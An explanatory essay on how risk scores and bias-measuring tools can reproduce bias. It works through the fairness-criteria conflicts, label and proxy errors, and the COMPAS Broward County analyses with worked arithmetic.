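# How tools meant to reduce or detect bias can reproduce it

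## What these tools are and why automated judgement was trusted

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of software to give systematically worse or less accurate results for some groups than for others, such as people of a particular race or sex. The debate about it involves two kinds of tool. A decision tool scores or sorts people for a decision such as bail, extra medical care or a job interview. In many US courts, for example, a program compares an arrested person's age, past convictions and other details with earlier cases, and gives the judge a number for the risk that the person will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. A bias-measuring tool is a statistic, test set or program that reports on bias itself. For example, an employer might paste a job advertisement into a program that marks phrases likely to put women off and labels the text "biased" or "neutral".

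Courts adopted decision tools partly to reduce prejudice. According to The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, supporters of pretrial tools wanted to jail fewer people before trial and to lessen racial bias by giving judges data-based criteria. Researchers later found racial disparities in some decision tools, including COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use, and a program that chose hospital patients for extra care.

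The harm at issue takes two forms, which Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, take from the scholar Kate Crawford. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a group a resource or an opportunity, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group. A mild case is writing "athlete" for men and "female athlete" for women, which treats men as the norm. Representational harm can occur without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an applicant whom a lender's software labels a credit risk but who still gets the loan. If the label is wrong, it may still leave the applicant thinking less of themselves.

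Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm, because refused loans and lost jobs leave records. Chien and Danks surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all pointed to visible behaviour, such as demeaning language, and left out changes in what people think and feel. They also warn that a negative association is not always a harm. For example, software that links less schooling to lower creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly, and the description may help someone design better policy. Counting stereotyped sentences is therefore an indirect way to measure representational harm, and evidence is needed to show how closely the count matches the harm.

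### The case for statistical judgement

People who make many similar decisions make them inconsistently. According to the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, different US judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this inconsistency "noise". Judges also release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

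Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have generally done better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. However, the formulas were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

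The gap is larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula used as nearly as possible the same information about the same kind of applicant. The formulas, some of which only added up scores, improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50% over the experts' overall impressions, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

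Kuncel and colleagues explain that a formula built from an expert's past ratings of candidates predicts better than the expert because it is consistent. The formula takes the average weight the expert gives to each piece of information, such as the test, the interview and the work history, and applies those weights to every candidate. The expert leans on the interview for one candidate and on past achievements for the next, and these departures from the average are usually mistakes. Experts are good at gathering information but much less good at combining it, and once a formula has used the information, their remaining insight adds little or nothing.

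For a long time, the evidence for structured assessment of offending risk was weaker than its reputation. The psychologist Jodi Viljoen's team searched 15 databases and found nine systematic reviews on the question. The reviews favoured structured assessment, but none had compared risk tools directly with unstructured judgement (Viljoen, Vargen et al., 2021). Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions in place of actual judgements of risk.

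Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) later compared the tools directly with unstructured judgement in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, which analysed 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, and the advantage remained after the team allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

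That result removes much of the doubt about average accuracy. It does not settle the objection in *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* that calling structured instruments simply "better" than clinicians is an oversimplification. One kind of error, calling harmless people dangerous, discredited psychiatrists' predictions of danger in the 1970s and 1980s. Average accuracy can improve while such errors remain common or concentrated in one group.

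Institutions acted before the better studies were available. The Conference of Chief Justices, whose members head the US state court systems, endorsed a policy paper on "evidence-based" pretrial release. Its resolution called for less reliance on bail schedules, which tie the price of release to the charge, and for more assessment of each defendant's risk of flight and danger to the public.

The strongest argument for these tools is that a written rule treats two people with the same details alike, whichever judge is on duty and whatever the hour. On this argument, developers can also leave race and sex out of the rule, it predicts better on average than the people it advises, and outsiders can test it. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) concede that algorithms as people now apply them can increase the risk of discrimination, but argue that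 an algorithm has to be specified far more exactly than human decisions usually are, which helps investigators find the discrimination. Anyone with access to the software can rerun a score with a defendant's details changed, which is impossible with a judge's past decision. A tool with some bias might therefore still be an improvement on a judge or recruiter with biases of their own.

Consistency removes only random error, so a steady bias remains. If a recruiter marks women down by a steady amount, a formula built from that recruiter's average weights will mark women down too, and will do so every time. Accuracy doesn't help either if the outcome being predicted is biased. Kuncel and colleagues used supervisors' ratings as one measure of job performance. Where supervisors underrate a group, a formula that predicts their ratings more accurately also reproduces the underrating more accurately.

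### The argument that the tools reproduce bias

Critics build on that weak point. Their argument has four steps:

1. A decision tool learns from records or judgements that an unequal society produced.
2. Its errors therefore fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
3. Its score nevertheless looks neutral, because it comes from data and a calculation.
4. People therefore find its errors harder to challenge than a prejudiced person's.

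In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had long promoted risk tools, withdrew its support from all of them, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". It said their data reflect structural racism in policing and the courts, and that "use of that data then deepens the inequity". The reversal carries some weight because the institute had been an advocate. But its statement gives reasons and no measurements. A tool deepens inequity only if it does worse than judges deciding alone, and those judges work inside the same institutions.

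**Learning from unequal records.** A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the training label. The label is often a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Courts can use arrests as a proxy for crime, for example, and a hospital may use the cost of care as a proxy for illness. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically but live in different neighbourhoods will build up different arrest records, and the model will learn to predict different levels of risk for them.

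Inputs can be proxies as well. Edenberg and Wood point out that race and ZIP code (the postal code) are closely linked in the United States. A tool can therefore pick up race from an address even after its developers have deleted the race column. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Pretrial risk assessment tools found to be subjective and biased*, newer pretrial tools use ZIP code, neighbourhood crime and employment status. This step can be tested by comparing the label with a better measure of what it stands for, such as medical tests of how sick patients are, and checking whether the gap differs by group.

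Testing this step for uneven errors requires records of scores and later outcomes for each group, and understanding the test requires some vocabulary. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 people whom a court released before trial.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored high-risk | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Scored low-risk | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

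The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the outcome before anyone applies a tool, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, here 140 of 700, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, here 90 of 300, or 30%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Both count the same 140 people, but the share of wrong flags is 140 of 350, or 40%, which is twice the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the chance that someone who will not be arrested again is wrongly flagged, while the share of wrong flags is the chance that a high score in front of a judge is wrong.

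Now suppose the same tool wrongly flags 280 of 700 such people in a second group. Its false positive rate there is 40%, so harmless members of that group are twice as likely to be wrongly given a high score as those in the first. The critics predict gaps like this in their second step, though a gap can have other causes, including a difference in base rates.

Any such table records arrests, so if the arrests are skewed, both the tool and the test of it are skewed. The table also covers only people whom judges released, because a court does not learn what a jailed person would have done if released.

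The Ford School says that people often praise risk tools as scientific because they regard data and calculations as objective. This is a claim about psychology, so records of scores and arrests cannot settle it. Testing it requires experiments that compare people who see a score with people who don't, or that compare how people respond to the same advice from a computer and from a person. Evidence that judges freely overrule scores would count against the claim.

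Critics and defenders contradict each other most directly on how hard it is to challenge an algorithmic decision. Edenberg and Wood argue that companies can deflect responsibility by pointing to the algorithm, and that someone harmed through a proxy is unlikely to prove unlawful discrimination without much more statistical evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues expect algorithms to make discrimination easier to detect. Both can be right, because they have different challengers in mind. A researcher with the software and thousands of cases can find a pattern that no observer of a human judge could establish. A defendant who has one score, and no access to the software or the other cases, may be worse off than someone who can cross-examine a witness. Lawsuits, appeals and audits would provide evidence on this question by showing who obtained the data, who contested a score, and what changed afterwards.

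Some of the four steps can hold without the others. For example, a tool might learn from skewed records and make uneven errors, but if everyone treats its scores with suspicion, people can see and correct the damage. Even if all four steps hold, the tool might still be fairer than the officials it advises, and only a comparison with those officials' own decisions can rule that out.

### From risk scores to measures of bias

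The argument above concerns decision tools, such as court risk scores, which predict something about a person. Those predictions can be checked, though imperfectly, against what happens later. The output of a bias-measuring tool is a claim about a text, a model or a hiring process, and there is no later event to check it against. Somebody has to decide first what counts as bias, and Edenberg and Wood show how widely the possible definitions vary, from a neutral deviation from some standard to prejudice and injustice.

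The impact ratio, a common measure in hiring, is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a screening program invites 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%) to interview, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so this result would justify a closer look.

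An instrument is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Suppose the employer adjusts the program until it invites 60 women as well, raising the impact ratio to 1.0. Suppose also that 60 people in each group are well qualified, and that the program invites all 60 of these men but only 30 of these women, filling the other 30 places with women who are not well qualified. Half the well-qualified women are not invited, despite the ratio of 1.0. The ratio is a valid measure of equal selection rates, but not of equal treatment for equally qualified people.

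This failure has little in common with the one that critics find in risk scores. The impact ratio is a division and learns from no records, so the first step of the critics' argument cannot apply to it. It fails because of what it leaves out. The argument fits more closely when the bias-measuring tool is itself a trained model. A text detector, which labels writing as toxic, hateful, stereotyped or biased, may learn from labels that people supplied, and those people may have misjudged some groups' ways of speaking. The analogy is therefore plausible, but to show that a given detector has this fault, someone still has to test it on text from different groups and count its errors.

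The two kinds of tool also cause harm differently. A faulty risk score can help keep a person in jail, while a faulty measure of bias does harm indirectly, by clearing a decision tool that discriminates or by prompting the removal of harmless writing. One company can have both kinds of tool, as did pymetrics, a hiring vendor that tested its own models for bias. Even then, whether the model is fair and whether the test is accurate are separate questions, because a test can correctly find a model unfair or give a misleading report on a fair one.

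## What the mathematics shows about measuring bias

To check whether a decision tool treats two groups alike, an auditor has to decide what "alike" means, find a record of what people actually did, and know who belongs to which group. Each step can give a misleading answer even if every calculation is correct, as fairly simple arithmetic shows.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

A judge who sees a high score cares about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, which was 60% in the earlier table of 1,000 released people. A defendant who would stay out of trouble cares more about a low false positive rate (FPR). Usually the PPV, the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR) cannot all be the same for every group, though it seems reasonable to want that.

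Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the reason while studying COMPAS, whose critics had compared error rates while its vendor compared predictive values. The quantities obey an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. For the earlier table, this is (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.7, or 20%, which matches the rate found there.

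In an invented example, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Arrested again | 600 | 480 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of those arrested) | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 260 | 208 |
| Not arrested again | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

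A high score is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who are later arrested. Yet among people who are not later arrested, members of group A are one and a half times as likely as members of group B to get a high score. More people in group A are later arrested, so the tool correctly flags more of them. Wrong flags rise in proportion, and they fall on a smaller number of people who are not later arrested.

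Chouldechova calculates the effect of such a gap under a simple rule that gives everyone with a high score the same extra penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score means 30 days in jail and a low score means none, people in group A who would not reoffend spend about 4.3 more days in jail on average than their counterparts in the other group.

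The developer can only move the gap from one measure to another. If the developer lowered group A's false positive rate to 29% and kept the PPV at 60%, the tool would miss 57% of the future arrests in group A, compared with 35% in group B. Equalising both error rates instead would raise the PPV in group A to 69%, and a judge would then have a reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best of these options in at least some cases.

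Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that run from 0 to 1. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
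- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Calibration implies that the scores in the group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If the base rates are 50% and 40%, and x and y are the same in both groups, x must equal both 1 − y and two thirds of 1 − y. This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

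The theorem holds for any way of producing scores, including human judgement. A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a tool has picked up prejudice, since an unprejudiced forecaster of the same accuracy could produce the same gap. The gap may still be harmful, and the base rates may be wrong.

### How much the conflict matters

The conflict shrinks as the groups' base rates get closer. If group B's base rate in the example were 45%, its false positive rate would be 35%, and at 49% it would be 42%, almost the same as group A's.

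Exact equality may also be unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if an auditor tolerates small differences. In the example with base rates of 50% and 40%, suppose the PPV is 62.5% in group A and 57.5% in group B, and the false negative rates are 37.5% and 32.5%. The false positive rates are then 37.5% and 33.3%. No measure differs by more than five points between the groups, although the original gap in false positive rates was more than 14. Bell and colleagues found that with a five-point tolerance, many combinations of error rates were acceptable when base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

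This limits the theorem's practical force, though the evidence from actual data is weaker than it may look. Bell and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets by using the known outcomes to search for lists of people that met all the criteria. Such a list proves that a fair selection exists, but a tool that has only the information available beforehand may be unable to find it. In some cases no suitable list existed, as with one Ukrainian school examination where the base rates were about 4% for girls and 11% for boys. Dividing people by both race and sex also tends to widen the differences in base rates. A five-point gap in false positive rates still means 50 more wrong flags for every 1,000 harmless people.

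Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, replies more radically that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and sending people at random to room A or room B. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. Nobody is worse off because of their room, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

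Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance, while room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Even so, the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Room B's coins are harder to predict because their chances are closer to even. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected, only calibration within groups is met. The example also shows that equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria but do not guarantee it.

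Hedden's argument establishes that a tool can fail a criterion without being unfair, though Hedden accepts that the failure may be evidence of unfairness. It is harder to say how far rooms resemble races. Hedden concedes that room membership, unlike race, is not a basis of historical oppression and does not influence people's features or behaviour, but holds that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a direct reply, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming its accuracy for others. On that view, the people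 in room B have no complaint, because nothing could make their coins easier to predict, but patients might have one if their medical records are thin because clinics neglected them.

Even calibration protects individuals less than it seems to. Its defenders often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women get a score of 0.5, and half of each sex are arrested again. The score is calibrated by sex. But if 70% of the younger people and 30% of the older people in each hundred are arrested, the score overstates the risk for older men and understates it for younger men. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because any other predictor makes mistakes that can be grouped together.

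There may be room for compromise between the criteria. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker relative of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. The harm an error does also depends on how the score is used. A false positive can deprive someone of their liberty when the score guides detention, but it gives them extra help when the score guides the offer of services. Mathematics cannot settle which error is worse. A report that a tool has "passed a bias test" is therefore of little use unless the auditor also states which criterion was used and why it suits the decision.

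### When the records are wrong

So far the calculations have treated the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose instead that two groups of 1,000 people each include 300 offenders, but police record offences by 150 of them in group A and only 90 in group B. A model that predicts the records perfectly will estimate an average risk of 15% for group A and 9% for group B, although 30% of each group offended.

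An auditor who checks the model against the same records will find no errors. Everyone it flagged has a record and everyone it cleared has none, so the false positive and false negative rates are zero in both groups. The model therefore falls under the theorem's exception for perfect prediction and meets all three of the theorem's conditions. But it misses 50% of the people who actually offended in group A and 70% of those in group B, and collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal this.

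The auditor could compare the shares flagged and would see 15% against 9%. But the auditor could not tell from the records whether that gap comes from behaviour or from policing, because the records could look exactly the same if group A did offend more.

How far real records resemble this example depends on the offence. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The records are biased if the chance of being caught differs by group. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report that, on limited evidence, unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violence. The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or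 sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Faulty labels are therefore a stronger objection to a tool that predicts any arrest than to one that predicts arrests for violence.

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated how much hidden offending it would take to change an audit's result. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants and that some white reoffenders had escaped arrest. In the COMPAS data, where scores had appeared to be calibrated by race, 20 hidden white reoffenders would have been enough to make the scores fail a calibration test, if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. Hidden offending can also make an audit find bias that isn't there. A tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but that finding could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders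 had gone unrecorded.

The same analysis also addresses the claim that unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. The team supposed that Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data actually reoffended at the same rate, and that the recorded difference came from hidden white reoffenders. Under most assumptions about which white defendants these were, the gaps in error rates grew. These calculations describe what could be true, and the figures of 20 people and 6.9% depend on placing the hidden offenders where they change the result most. They show that the audits are fragile, but not that the audits reached the wrong answer.

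The usual advice to give a model as much information as possible can also fail when the labels are faulty. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests, so that person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested, because their neighbourhood is still heavily policed. A model that is trained on arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore give the lower-risk person the higher score.

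The general rule is that developers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it is linked to the record in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. This rule is hard to apply because the link to the true outcome usually cannot be observed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrest cases but had to simulate the offending. Including neighbourhood can improve the prediction where it strongly affects behaviour or where the errors in the record are random.

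Adding more people from the affected group can also make a model less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which even a small proportion of incorrect labels for a disadvantaged group could widen the gap between groups in how many true cases the model caught. Even with fairly weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data altogether could be better than including it. Underrepresenting the group had no clear effect on fairness when its labels were correct.

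An auditor can escape these problems only with a better measure of the outcome, which is sometimes available in medicine but rarely for crime.

### When the group labels are wrong

Auditors often do not know who belongs to which group, so they use software to guess. Suppose an auditor uses a classifier to estimate the share of women in 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, and 100 of those people (10%) are women. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the women and 90% of the men. It therefore labels 95 women and 90 men as women, and the reported share is 18.5%, nearly twice the true share.

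In general, if p is now the true share of women, a is the classifier's accuracy on women and b is its accuracy on men, then:

Observed share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The error is large because men are so numerous that misclassifying a small share of them adds almost as many false "women" as there are real ones. With these accuracies, the classifier overstates the share of women when the true share is below two thirds and understates it when the true share is above that. The classifier also understates change. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise by only 8.5 points, from 18.5% to 27%. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) applies the same formula to AI-generated pictures and reports a relative error of about 5% even with a classifier that was about 97% accurate.

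Anyone who knows a and b can undo the distortion by solving for p:

p = (observed share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example this is (0.185 − 0.10) / 0.85, which gives back the true 10%. The correction fails when a and b add up to 1, because the classifier is then equally likely to apply the label "woman" to a man or a woman, and its output contains no information about the true share. When the sum is close to 1, the correction is possible but nearly useless. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

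A more common problem is that a and b were measured on different material from the images being studied. A developer might measure them on photographs of celebrities and then apply them to computer-generated faces. If the true accuracy on men in the new pictures is 86% instead of 90%, the classifier will label 22.1% of the faces as women, and the corrected figure will be 14%, still well above the true 10%. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the result. An observed share of 8% would give an impossible corrected share of about −2%, which means the accuracies are wrong or the sample is too small. The formula also assumes that everyone belongs to one of two categories, so it can't account for people whom neither label fits.

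Guessing race from names and addresses also makes bias harder to measure, because the mistakes are not random. Lenders and regulators may use such guesses to check for unequal treatment when they have no record of applicants' race. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 Black applicants and 80% of 3,000 white applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A program labels 1,000 of these applicants as Black, of whom 700 are Black, and 3,000 as white, of whom 2,700 are white.

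| | Approved, if mistakes are random | Approved, if mistakes follow neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled Black | 66% | 54% |
| People labelled white | 78% | 82% |
| Measured gap | 12 points | 28 points |

Random mistakes mix the two groups, which makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. In the right-hand column, the program mislabels Black applicants in richer, mostly white areas and white applicants in poorer areas. The lender approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. The measured gap then partly reflects wealth and is larger than the real one. The lender's treatment of each race and the program's accuracy are the same in both columns, so knowing the accuracy is not enough to correct the result.

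*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the statistical models that lenders and regulators use. When these models rely on guessed race, the disparity they estimate is a weighted mixture of the effects for different groups. The paper recommends using such tests as a diagnostic tool rather than as a definitive measure of discrimination. It suggests that trusted third parties could run audits, or that institutions could link their data to real records of race in ways that protect privacy.

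## Records of court risk scores and hospital care programmes

The two decision tools that outsiders have studied most closely are COMPAS, the court risk score, and a commercial program that picks hospital patients for extra care. For both, analysts obtained real people's scores and compared them with what later happened to those people.

### What COMPAS is for

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. According to Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the company designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Courts later began using it. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and Wisconsin judges have seen it in the background reports they read before sentencing. According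 to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS has been used to assess more than a million people since 1998.

Staff fill in 137 questions from records or from an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two of these questions as examples: whether the defendant's parents have ever been to jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Race is not an input. The software scores several risks from 1 to 10, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a new violent offence. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

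The company keeps its calculations secret, but it gave reporters an outline of the formula, which ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes as including education and employment. Two years later, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the company said that the prediction uses only six items. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders cannot check either.

### Error rates in Broward County

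For years, hardly anyone tested such tools for racial bias. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 US risk tools in 2013. For most of them, they found only one or two US studies of whether the tool predicted reoffending, and the tool's developers had often run those studies. Desmarais could find no substantial set of US studies on race.

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, did its own test, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction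 of reoffending.

They had two years of information on 7,214 people. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
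| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scores that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that COMPAS predicted equally well whatever the defendant's race. The last row of the table largely supports this. A medium or high score was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white defendants, and if anything slightly more reliable.

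Both sides had their arithmetic right. ProPublica divided the 805 wrong flags by the 1,795 Black defendants whom police did not arrest again. Northpointe's argument depends on dividing the 1,369 correct flags by all 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score. The two results can differ because Black and white defendants were rearrested at different rates, as Chouldechova's identity shows. If Northpointe had cut the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate of 23% and kept 63% of their flags correct, COMPAS would have given low scores to 62% of the Black defendants whom police later arrested, compared with 48% of the white ones.

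Northpointe's formula gave elevated scores to 805 Black defendants who then had no new arrest. Even if the company built no prejudice into the formula, it is reasonable to ask why such errors affect Black people so much more often.

ProPublica also made an argument that does not depend on error rates. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history, current charge and whether police later arrested the defendant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This suggests that other items in the questionnaire, perhaps those on work or schooling, raised their scores. However, the model was crude because it sorted people into only three age bands, although age was the strongest predictor of a high score. A difference in exact ages could therefore appear as a difference by race.

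The scores for violent crime performed worse. Only 20% of the people with a medium or high score were later arrested for a violent offence, and the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Northpointe's defence also fails when women are compared with men. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. An official who read a high score the same way for both sexes would therefore overestimate a woman's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The gap between the sexes got much less attention than the racial gap, though it is easier to fix.

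### Problems with the Broward data

ProPublica's data had errors too. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75% had been matched to the wrong criminal records. A larger error was discovered later. Among people it had followed for less than two years, ProPublica kept those with a new arrest but dropped those without one, which left too many reoffenders in the data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

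The mistake barely changes the main finding. The false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new arrest, so adding extra reoffenders doesn't affect it, and the false negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders. The share of medium and high scores that were right does change, because it depends on how many people are in each group. If the overall error rates stay the same and the reoffending rate falls to 36.2%, that share is about 52%, not the 61% in ProPublica's figures. Correcting the mistake therefore weakens the evidence that COMPAS is accurate more than it weakens ProPublica's criticism of it.

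One county's records cannot show that risk tools in general behave this way. ProPublica cites Kevin Whiteacre's 2006 study of another tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, based on 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men and 27.7% of the white men as high-risk. But Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp examined the records of about 34,000 federal offenders and concluded that Black offenders' higher average scores on the federal courts' tool did not come from bias. Both results are compatible with the Broward figures, since an unbiased score can still produce unequal error rates.

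### Comparison with untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants. The descriptions gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences, but not race. The participants guessed whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65%.

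Simple formulas were about as accurate as COMPAS. One used only age and the number of prior convictions. Another used the seven details given to the participants and was right 66.6% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Both formulas are short enough to print on a card for a defendant to check, so the results weaken the case for a secret formula.

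The participants also overpredicted reoffending by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white ones, without knowing anybody's race. This was probably because they relied on past offences, and Black defendants had more on record. Anybody who predicts arrests from arrest histories may produce a similar gap, which suggests that the one in COMPAS's predictions doesn't come from a quirk of the software.

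Equivant said in a statement that the study's results confirmed that COMPAS "achieves good predictability" and met the usual standard for such tools, as quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). That standard is 0.70 for ranking accuracy, which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would score 0.50. ProPublica's figure for COMPAS was between 0.64 and 0.66. Farid said that he and Dressel did not want courts to abandon the tools, only to understand them.

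The experiment also made the task easier for people than it is in court. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) points out that participants saw only a few facts, all of them useful, and learned after each guess whether it was right. A judge reads long reports and victims' statements, watches how the defendant behaves, and may never learn whether the defendant reoffended.

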